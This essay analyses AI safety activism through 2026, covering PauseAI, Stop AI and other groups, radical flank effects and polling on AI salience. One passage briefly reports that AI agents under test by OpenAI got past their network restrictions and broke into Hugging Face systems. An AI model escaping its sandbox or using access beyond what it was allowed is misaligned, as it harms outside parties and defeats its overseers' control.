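People who feared advanced AI worked in universities, think tanks and AI companies for years before any of them marched. The Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005 and has since closed. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, started in 2014. Morgan (2026) describes an insider tradition in which researchers tried to influence companies' safety procedures and government policy, and worried that campaigning would damage their credibility. The movement therefore had moderates long before it had a radical flank, but they were experts and had no large membership.

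In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders and experts signed a Future of Life Institute letter that asked companies to pause AI development. In May, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the technology. Weeks later, the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Protesters would soon target these companies, whose leaders had already publicly acknowledged the danger.

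ControlAI, which grew out of an AI startup in 2023, was the most professional of the new campaign groups. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, it runs advertising campaigns and lobbies politicians but doesn't organize demonstrations. It has persuaded members of both Houses of the British Parliament to sign a statement on extinction risk. It is less moderate within the AI safety movement, where it strongly criticizes the main funder, now called Coefficient Giving.

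### PauseAI and the break with Stop AI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, and the group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It wants a temporary pause in training the most powerful general AI systems. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the idea came from the Future of Life Institute's letter and that the institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder. An established expert organization therefore inspired the protesters and later funded much of their work, whereas the early view expects radicals to prepare the ground for moderates.

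PauseAI's protests were legal and, at first, small. In May 2024 it announced demonstrations in 14 cities, and about 20 people came to the one in London. ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024) quotes a PauseAI leader calling the group's methods "very moderate" and hoping it would be "the moderate base for a lot of organizations in this space." The leader seems to have expected more radical groups to appear.

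Stop AI appeared the same year. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had both been involved in PauseAI but wanted to use civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American organization, told Goldman. Stop AI also goes further than PauseAI in its demands. It wants a permanent international ban on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks, or anything more capable.

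On February 22, 2025, Stop AI members chained the front doors of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters shut and sat down outside. KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reports three arrests. The group also treated AI safety insiders as opponents. That month, one of its protesters climbed on stage at a conference of the effective altruism movement, which provides much of the money for AI safety, and called the speaker a murderer. In April, another shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist who has warned about the risks of AI. PauseAI's American organization says it has never worked with Stop AI.

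### The hunger strikes and the lockdown of 2025

On September 1, 2025, Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. Days later, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, and Denys Sheremet began hunger strikes outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi fainted and ended his strike within about a week, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025). Reichstadter's strike lasted 30 days.

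All three went on hunger strike, a drastic but legal tactic. Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop developing its most advanced AI altogether. Trazzi instead wanted DeepMind's chief executive to promise not to release new frontier models if the other leading companies agreed to pause, according to The Hans India's *Activists Launch Hunger Strike Against AI Development*. Several technology and business publications covered the strikes, but Morgan reports that neither company responded.

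Transformer lists Reichstadter's strike among Stop AI's actions, but Morgan says Reichstadter had left the group in August after internal disputes. Few newspaper readers would have known whether he was still a member.

Stop AI was meanwhile becoming milder. That autumn it elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who thought people shut down when they are too frightened. The group also began to talk about issues besides extinction. Kirchner apparently saw this as a retreat. In November he allegedly assaulted Hall during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Callers told the police that he was threatening to kill people at OpenAI's offices, and on November 21 the company told its staff to shelter in place. Stop AI denounced his actions and said it had warned the authorities and AI companies. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing the following April.

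Stop AI was the radical flank of its movement, but it still had to distance itself from someone more radical. The Center for AI Safety, a more established nonprofit that published the 2023 statement on extinction, had faced a milder version of this problem earlier in 2025. It hired the podcaster John Sherman to run its public outreach, then parted with him after it emerged that he had called burning down AI laboratories a "proper reaction" to the risks.

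### Pull the Plug and the marches of 2026

The next new group, Pull the Plug, launched in Britain in January 2026. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* names its founders as Harry Atkinson, who had worked in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion. The group wants citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how AI should develop. Some of its activists came from Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, so it drew experienced people from the climate movement, much as the Clamshell Alliance had drawn them from the antiwar movement.

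In October the Guardian reported, in an article reposted by Formosa Deportiva, that Pull the Plug had about 300 members, most of them aged 20 to 40. Its anonymous funder works in the AI industry. Members have interrupted an AI conference and a dinner where an executive of the chip maker Nvidia was due to speak. Maxime Fournes, the chief executive of PauseAI Global, calls such direct action "extremely counterproductive" and thinks it lets AI companies portray the whole movement as criminal.

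The two groups still work together on legal protests. On February 28 they and others marched past AI companies' offices in London. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people and called it the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI. Pull the Plug claimed 500 over the day, including an assembly after the march. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn only a few dozen. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes Pull the Plug as concerned with AI's existing harms and treats the march as a success in coalition building.

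Trazzi organized marches in San Francisco under the name Stop the AI Race. Nearly 200 people joined the one in March, including members of PauseAI and Stop AI, even though PauseAI's American organization would not work with Stop AI. About 400 people marched on July 11. The group asks every major AI company to commit publicly to a pause if all the others credibly do the same. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reports that the group's website cites a January interview in which DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answered a question about such a pause with "I think so."

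### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On April 10, 2026, a man allegedly attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then went to the company's headquarters and made threats there. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old suspect, whose lawyer said he had been in a mental health crisis.

PauseAI and Stop AI both said he was not a member, but he had used their public forums. PauseAI said he had posted 34 messages on its open chat server over two years, none of which explicitly called for violence. On Stop AI's forum, he had asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The group said he stopped posting after it told him yes. Both groups condemned the attack. Stop AI said it had removed Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025 and that its current leaders were committed to nonviolence.

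A lone attacker can still produce a flank effect, because the effect depends on whom outsiders associate him with. The sociologist Doug McAdam told Duffy, in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, that violent outbursts have sometimes made moderates more credible. He thought the movement was "gaining visibility and leverage" even as people criticized its fringe. But the visibility also distracted PauseAI. Elmore was traveling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and had to spend part of the trip answering questions about the suspect.

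OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works on AI safety at the company, publicly objected to grouping all the critics together. He softened his objection after reading Lehane's full remarks, so the exchange is only weak evidence that the company was blaming moderates for the attack.

The groups can't fully prevent this sort of association, because anyone can join an open forum. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI safety campaigns, thinks that constant talk of extinction can radicalize anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, by contrast thinks nonviolent organizing gives such people "something other than violence to do." One case isn't enough to show who is right, and nobody knows how many frightened people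 the groups have steered away from violence.

Other attacks that year came from outside these organizations. Three days before the attack on Altman's home, someone targeted the home of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note opposing data centers. In September, vandals damaged Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Far-left or anarchist groups claimed responsibility for attacks on infrastructure in France and Germany and linked the attacks to both AI and the climate. Unlike the suspect in the April attack, these groups were organized, but they weren't part of the AI safety movement.

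### Arrests and a jail sentence in August

On August 10 more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of the Washington building that houses OpenAI's lobbying office. Police arrested 13 of them after two hours. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) identifies the organizers as QuitGPT, an anti-AI group, and the Sunrise Movement, which had occupied Nancy Pelosi's office in 2018. They wanted politicians to "Dump Big Tech", and spoke about jobs, drinking water and tech companies' spending on elections. The protest used a radical tactic for fairly ordinary left-wing demands. An AI safety lobbyist would have gained little from looking moderate by comparison unless officials saw her as a moderate member of the same movement.

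Four days later Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, went to jail for her part in Stop AI's blockade of February 2025. A jury had convicted her on four misdemeanor counts, and the judge dismissed one of them on free-speech grounds. She was sentenced to 14 days and had to serve seven. She was the first person jailed after a conviction over an AI protest. Supporters call her the first person jailed over one at all, but KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* reports that Reichstadter had already spent time in jail in December 2025 for allegedly breaking an order to stay away from OpenAI.

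Some respected experts sided with Kaufmyn. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, testified in her defense and was quoted in NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* as saying she had "stood up for her beliefs and is being punished." David Krueger, a Montreal academic who founded the campaign group Evitable, suggested that history might remember her as the Rosa Parks of AI risk. Millicent Fawcett had similarly supported the first suffragette prisoners in 1906, before the violence increased. But Russell evidently didn't persuade the jurors, and the district attorney said their verdict rejected the idea that protesters were free to endanger public safety.

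About 20 people came when Stop AI announced her sentence outside City Hall. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the group had struggled to gain support in San Francisco despite growing public concern about AI. Kaufmyn said Stop AI would now concentrate on persuading the city's legislators, a moderate tactic for a group that still wants a permanent ban.

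### The Hugging Face intrusion, Coxon's resignation and new volunteers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past their network restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that superintelligent AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade."

PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups rose after both the Hugging Face intrusion and Coxon's warning. The Guardian reported that they doubled to about 100 a week after the intrusion, which implies about 50 a week before it. They reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, nearly seven times the rate after the intrusion. The Guardian also reported a fourfold increase over August and September, which is probably an average over several weeks.

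The intrusion fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than Coxon's resignation did, because it was sudden and revealed a possible harm. But the damage was inside computer systems, and the details came out gradually. Many more people signed up after the resignation, even though it revealed no new harm. Coxon's warning may have been easier to understand than a report about a network intrusion. It also came after weeks of alarming news, which fits the research suggesting that several events together matter more than any one of them.

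It is hard to credit radicals with much of this growth. The Washington occupation and Kaufmyn's jailing took place between the two events and may have drawn some volunteers, but the largest increase coincided with a warning from an insider. PauseAI also organized protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, which probably brought in concerned people who would not otherwise have taken part. The figures come from PauseAI and don't show how many of these volunteers stayed.

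The new interest didn't immediately bring larger protests in San Francisco. Stop the AI Race led another march there on September 17, after OpenAI had disclosed six cases of worrying behavior by its models. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) describes dozens of protesters, compared with about 400 in July. The protesters now also wanted a global treaty and asked the companies' employees to quit. The lower turnout need not mean that people had lost interest, since the July march was on a Saturday and this one was on a Thursday. Filling in a form also takes much less time than marching. In London, a later PauseAI march drew hundreds of people, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

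Older organizations outside the AI safety movement were growing too. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a century-old charity that opposes data centers and building on green land, told the Guardian that its supporter list had grown from 400 to 4,000. Its members examine cooling systems and file freedom of information requests. Someone worried about a data center may never come across the extinction argument, so this growth is poor evidence of support for a pause.

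### Anthropic's flotation

Two groups protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on November 19, 2026, the company's first day on the stock market, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*. The first group included former researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, among them Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs a nonprofit that studies the future of AI. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors without human involvement. At noon, members of the second group, Stop AI, sat down in front of the entrance, and the police arrested four of them. Reichstadter spoke at the Stop AI protest as a co-founder of the group, although it had said in April that it had removed him.

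The crowd was small for such a widely reported event. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* gives a figure of more than 100 people. UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*, which relays another Guardian report, gives about three dozen by 11 a.m., before the blockade. Both figures could be right if more people arrived later. About 30 others protested at the Nasdaq exchange in New York over issues that included immigration enforcement, war and the environment.

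The flotation brought reporters, but investors weren't deciding whether to allow recursive self-improvement. Coxon said, "It literally doesn't matter whether they invest." Anthropic conceded in its prospectus that letting AI systems design their successors unsupervised would be unsafe, so the former researchers could point out that the company agreed with them about the danger. The blockade may have drawn attention away from that argument or brought it more coverage. Counting the articles from that day that mentioned only the arrests would help show which.

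Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside the same building four days after the flotation. He listed eight conditions, any one of which would end the strike, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). One was that Anthropic put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products. Another was that it stop all its AI research and spend at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. He would also stop if his health fell below limits he had set. A second protester joined him for a planned four-day fast. Callender was still there on December 2, his tenth day, when Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, described a gap between the movement's sense of urgency and its willingness to take drastic measures.

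### Which groups are radical, and to whom

Few of these groups are radical in every respect. The last column below gives a rough judgment by the standards of ordinary politics.

| Group | Main demand | Tactics | Size | Radical in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Political action on extinction risk | Lobbying and advertising | No figure | Neither |
| PauseAI | A temporary pause in training the most powerful AI | Legal protest and lobbying | Groups in 17 countries; hundreds at its largest marches | Demand |
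| Stop the AI Race | A pause by each company if all the others agree | Legal marches | About 400 in July 2026 | Demand |
| Campaigners against recursive self-improvement | A global ban on it | Legal rallies | Perhaps 100 in November 2026 | Demand |
| Pull the Plug | Binding citizens' assemblies on AI | Marches and disrupting events | About 300 members | Tactics |
| Sunrise Movement and QuitGPT | Politicians should "Dump Big Tech" | Occupation | Over 30 at the Washington protest | Tactics |
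| Stop AI | A permanent ban on AGI and anything beyond it | Blockades | About 20 at a 2026 press conference | Both |

An AI company's management would probably find PauseAI's demand more threatening than Pull the Plug's, because a pause would halt the company's main work while a citizens' assembly might not. PauseAI's leaders judge radicalism mostly by tactics, so they see Pull the Plug as the radical group. Many of PauseAI's members like technology and object when journalists call the group "anti-AI", but Weiss-Blatt regards the group's warnings about extinction as dangerous in themselves. Stop AI's insults probably did more than its proposed ban to make it look extreme to older AI safety experts, since some of them also want development to stop.

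Much of the public may not distinguish between the groups. PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names, and Goldman's article, published three years after PauseAI began, had to explain which was which. Elmore expects the distinction to get clearer as AI becomes a major national issue and people learn more about it.

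## Whether AI safety activism is early or late

AI safety activism still looks early in terms of public attention, because very few Americans mention AI when pollsters ask them to name the country's biggest problem. Its organization is at a late stage, since expert groups worked on the issue for years before anyone protested. Whether it has reached the bargaining stage depends on the demand. Companies and politicians are discussing audits and safety standards, but nobody with the power to order a pause has offered one.

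### Worry without salience

Most Americans worry about AI when a pollster brings it up, but few bring it up themselves.

| Question | Pollster, 2026 | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Are you concerned that AI could threaten human survival? | Quinnipiac, September | 73% |
| Is AI developing too fast? | AP-NORC, published in October | 64% |
| Is AI among the most important issues for your vote? | AP-NORC, October | 35% |
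| Is data-center construction extremely important to your vote? | Gallup, October, registered voters only | 30% |
| What is the country's most important problem? | Gallup, September | 1% named computers or technology |

Someone could give the answers about human survival reported in Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) without having thought about the subject. The same is true of the question about speed, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The question about voting is more demanding, but people could evidently choose several issues, since 85 percent in the same poll chose the economy and 64 percent the war with Iran, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

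The last row is the best measure of salience because it is the only open-ended question. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no separate category for AI, so most answers about AI probably fall under "advancement of computers/technology". In August and September, 1 percent named that category, up from less than half a percent from May to July. In a sample of a thousand, one person could account for the difference. Some people who fear losing their jobs to AI may have answered "unemployment", but that was also at 1 percent. By comparison, 30 percent named the government or poor leadership.

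A low figure doesn't mean that an issue is obscure, since the environment was also at 1 percent in September. An issue that has not yet peaked can look the same in this poll as one that peaked long ago. Gallup also began its September interviews on the first of the month, so many people answered before most of that month's alarming news. Pew's surveys suggest that concern about AI is still growing. In 2021, Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one. By June 2026 the ratio was more than five to one, at 52 percent to 9.

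Public worry about AI is older than the protests. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that 72 percent of voters already preferred to slow AI down in July 2023, when PauseAI was two months old. The think tank that commissioned the poll favors caution, and YouGov, which conducted it, draws on people who sign up to take surveys. Roser excludes polls of that kind because they can be badly biased. But the later, more reliable surveys also find that the public is wary, so the activists probably didn't create this opinion, and the issue seems to lack public attention more than public agreement.

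That agreement has limits. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want AI development to slow down, but very few want it to stop. Most think the country must develop AI faster than China does. Stop AI's proposal for a permanent ban is therefore far from public opinion. PauseAI's proposal for a temporary pause is closer, and polls that Holly Elmore cited in 2023 found 51 to 61 percent support for a pause.

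### Extinction, jobs and data centers

"Concern about AI" covers several fears, which may be at different stages. About eight in ten people told AP-NORC that it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. But jobs seem to come to mind more easily. A Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press that his main worry was self-driving trucks, and then brought up *The Terminator*. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports that 27 percent of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year.

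Data centers are easier to campaign against than extinction risk, partly because people can see them. A Quinnipiac poll found that 72 percent of adults opposed having one built in their community. Residents can also complain to someone, such as a council that can refuse permission. A group that protests about extinction may end up drawing attention to electricity bills instead.

AI could also become a partisan issue. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats call the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. Pew found a much smaller gap, with 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans more concerned than excited about AI, and CBS News found that views didn't closely follow party. If the gap widens, opponents will find it easier to treat everyone worried about AI as one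 hostile camp, which is how negative flank effects usually start.

### Downs's conditions applied to AI

Downs thought the problems that go through his cycle usually harm a minority, benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and don't stay exciting for long. AI clearly meets only the second condition. The companies that build it and their investors profit from it, and CBS News found that more workers expect AI to make their jobs easier than harder.

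Downs thought attention fades from problems that harm a small minority, 15 percent of people or less, because most people have no regular reminder of them. Human extinction caused by AI would harm everyone, so it doesn't meet his condition, but attention to the risk may still fade for the same reason, because people have no regular reminder of a disaster that hasn't happened. By contrast, if a fifth of workers lost their jobs to AI, they and their families would think about it every day, and the issue might never go through the cycle.

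New models and incidents have so far kept the issue exciting by giving reporters something fresh to cover. Interest could still drop quickly if the incidents stopped or became routine, as it did when the riots of the 1960s were no longer on the evening news.

Downs also expected the public to notice the drawbacks of a solution only after a period of enthusiasm. Americans already seem to be weighing the drawbacks of slowing AI, such as losing medical discoveries or falling behind China, although hardly any name AI as the country's main problem. So they may never go through a stage of believing the problem is easy to solve. Downs thought concern about the environment would fade more slowly than most concerns, partly because pollution threatened almost everyone. Concern about AI might last longer for the same reason, but it would first have to become prominent.

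### Late for officials, early for voters

The expert organizations had won concessions before the protests grew. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, written in November 2025, credits insiders with helping to bring about President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act. The organizations survived, but President Trump later rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law.

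Officials who have dealt with these experts for years can easily tell them apart from Stop AI, but most voters probably can't name any of them. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argues that only a small expert audience knows the field's history, so public protests will shape what everyone else thinks AI safety is. If he is right, the radical flank comes late for officials but early for voters, who may not have heard of any AI safety group before a blockade. The same protest could then have a positive effect on officials and a negative one on the public.

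Opponents have also organized. Leading the Future, a network of political fundraising committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor the industry. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Radicals who damaged the movement's reputation would give these opponents material for well-funded campaigns against it.

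### Who is ready to bargain, and over what

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to pace the development of its most advanced AI, and Sam Altman agreed. But a company that slows down alone loses business to rivals that don't, so the cost of a settlement, M in the earlier inequality, depends on what the others do. The companies may therefore be less ready to settle than these statements suggest.

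Suppose a pause would cost a company $20 billion if it paused alone and $2 billion if all its rivals paused too, while protests cost it $10 million a year. The direct cost of the protests is too small to make it pause in either case, but they could matter indirectly, by making employees leave or a harsh law more likely. A government could also reduce the cost of pausing to $2 billion by binding every company at once. On these figures, the most useful thing a protester could get from a company is support for a binding rule.

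The American government has so far refused to impose a slowdown. Trump opposes one because he fears it would give China an advantage, although 67 percent of adults told AP-NORC that they disapproved of his handling of AI. In September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Bargaining over audits has therefore reached a later stage than bargaining over a pause.

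Moderate proposals can also fail. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and undergo yearly audits. Several leading AI companies opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The following year the US Senate removed a proposed ban on state AI laws from a larger bill, with 99 senators in favor of the removal. Leicht credits popular opposition, which the Trump ally Steve Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn helped channel, and he thinks PauseAI contributed little by comparison. This is some evidence that moderates can use existing public support without a radical flank.

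The Congress elected on November 3, 2026, takes office in January with little direction from voters on AI. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found that voters cared most about the economy, healthcare and the Iran war. About four in ten adults trust neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters think their own party would handle it better. That gives members of either party room to take up the issue. The public would probably welcome a moderate bill, since 86 percent told Quinnipiac in September that they supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development.

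### A deadline set by the technology

Many AI safety activists expect AI to surpass people within a few years. For them, "late" can also mean that too little time remains before then for a campaign to work. A movement could be early in all three usual senses and still be late in this one.

Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from how quickly British abolitionists changed public opinion. But Transformer points out that Parliament took twenty years to ban the slave trade after campaigners formed their committee in 1787, and about thirty more to end slavery. Just Stop Oil's much narrower demand about licenses became policy within about three years. Someone who expects a crisis by 2030 therefore has reason to prefer narrow demands, or to hope that an accident speeds up policy change.

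Elmore argued in 2023 against delaying the campaign for a pause until just before superintelligence, when some people think a pause would be most useful because researchers could study the most relevant models. She said that nobody knows where that point is, that breaking a pause so close to it would be disastrous, and that winning a pause will take an unknown amount of time. This is a good argument for starting public advocacy early, but a weaker one for civil disobedience, because if a blockade drove away the movement's allies, a short deadline would leave little time to win them back.

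### The dispute among advocates

Elmore based her case for public advocacy on a change in public attention. She thought AI safety had relied on insiders because the public would once have dismissed the subject as science fiction. She thought people could discuss it after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and that a campaign for a pause would make insiders' proposals look moderate. She compared this with animal advocacy, where meat companies are more willing to make voluntary promises if they would otherwise face activists who break into farms and film the animals.

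She was therefore assuming that moderates were established and that the audience already knew of the problem, which is closer to the late view than the early one. She also expected one group's conduct to do less damage to the others as AI became better known. Company leaders now talk about slowing down, as she hoped, though it is hard to show that protesters persuaded them. But after the attack on Altman's home, she had to answer questions about the suspect, which made it look doubtful that groups would do each other less damage.

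Leicht thinks the public already supports AI regulation, and that building a movement would spoil this support. Politicians took the opposition to the ban on state laws seriously because it looked spontaneous. If they learned that a few AI safety donors had paid to organize it, they could dismiss it. He accepts that radical flanks can help moderates who look clearly distinct from them, but thinks this very unlikely when the same donors fund both. He also expects populist causes to take over any large movement, because the policies that would make AI safer keep changing and one that size can't easily change its demands. He would prefer narrow groups, such as artists campaigning on copyright.

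Some later events fit Leicht's account. PauseAI's largest funder is an established expert organization, and the activists who occupied the lobby below OpenAI's Washington office spoke mainly about issues other than safety. But PauseAI's biggest rise in volunteers followed a researcher's resignation, which no donor had arranged. Polls also show no sign that the protests have reduced public concern, though they don't measure how officials see the moderates, which is Leicht's main worry.

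Charlie Harrison, an animal welfare researcher who had taken part in AI protests, made a different argument for restraint in an earlier comment. Harrison thought more radical tactics would not help then because AI companies and governments were saying they intended to regulate. Harrison was assuming a late bargaining stage, but on the late view that is when pressure helps most, because the target is ready to deal. Another commenter replied that companies often fail to do what they intend, so more confrontational groups might hold them to it. The veto in California and the end of Biden's order support that reply. Now that company leaders are promising restraint again, Harrison's argument may apply again, but activists have more reason to ask for something binding.

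Like Leicht, Maxime Fournes argues against direct action on the assumption that outsiders can't or won't tell the groups apart. Pull the Plug and Stop AI accept that risk because they think polite protest is too easy to ignore. The hunger striker Michaël Trazzi told Transformer that a one-day protest puts no pressure on a company and that activists have to come back every day and be annoying. He also thinks the public already agrees and that activists need to get people to use their political voice. Gallup's figures support his view that more people agree than act, but they don't show that annoying a company is the best way to get people to act.

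Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, who takes a position between these, told Transformer that a flank can help everyone by drawing attention to an issue, or tarnish the whole movement, especially if it turns violent. She thinks the climate movement can use many tactics at once because its groups all want to limit warming. People who worry about AI have no such common goal, and she suggests that they meet regularly to look for one. She thinks Insulate Britain's protests helped moderate groups win policy changes. Rising energy bills may explain those changes just as well.

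### What the four views imply for protest now

The early view is that activists should try to make AI salient now, while few people name it as a major problem. But most people have already heard of AI, so more headlines are not enough. Protesters would have to get reporters to explain a particular danger, and a lawful rally with former researchers as speakers probably does this better than getting arrested for blocking a doorway. The early view supports civil disobedience only if it gets reporters to explain the danger when lawful protest can't.

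People who hold the late view would concentrate on audits and safety standards, which moderates have proposals for and some decision-makers are already discussing. Marches could show the new Congress that voters care about these measures. On this view, a permanent ban is a poor demand because nobody will bargain over it. Disruption would also have to stop once talks became serious, and no moderate AI safety group has enough influence over Stop AI to promise that.

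If events matter most, moderates should finish drafting their bills before the next serious incident and have people ready to rally within days of it. Lawful protest suits this plan because more people will come at short notice if they don't risk jail. A blockade right after an incident could shift attention from the company's mistake to the protesters.

If nobody chooses when a radical flank appears, advice about timing will have little effect on the radicals, but moderates can still decide how to respond. If the interest seen in September 2026 fades, the people who remain will tend to be the most committed, and some may want to escalate. Moderates would benefit from setting clear rules on nonviolence and finding useful, lawful work for new volunteers before that happens.

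There is strong evidence that AI has low salience in the United States and that moderates came before protesters. The bargaining stage is much less certain, because a new incident or a change of mind in the White House could alter it within days. Any answer to whether a nonviolent flank is helping or hurting AI safety moderates is close to a guess. Researchers could find out by surveying people's support for an expert group before and after a planned blockade, as they did with Just Stop Oil, though far fewer people would notice a Stop AI protest. Until they do, lawful protest is the safer choice on all four views, because it does the moderates less harm if the activists have misjudged the stage.
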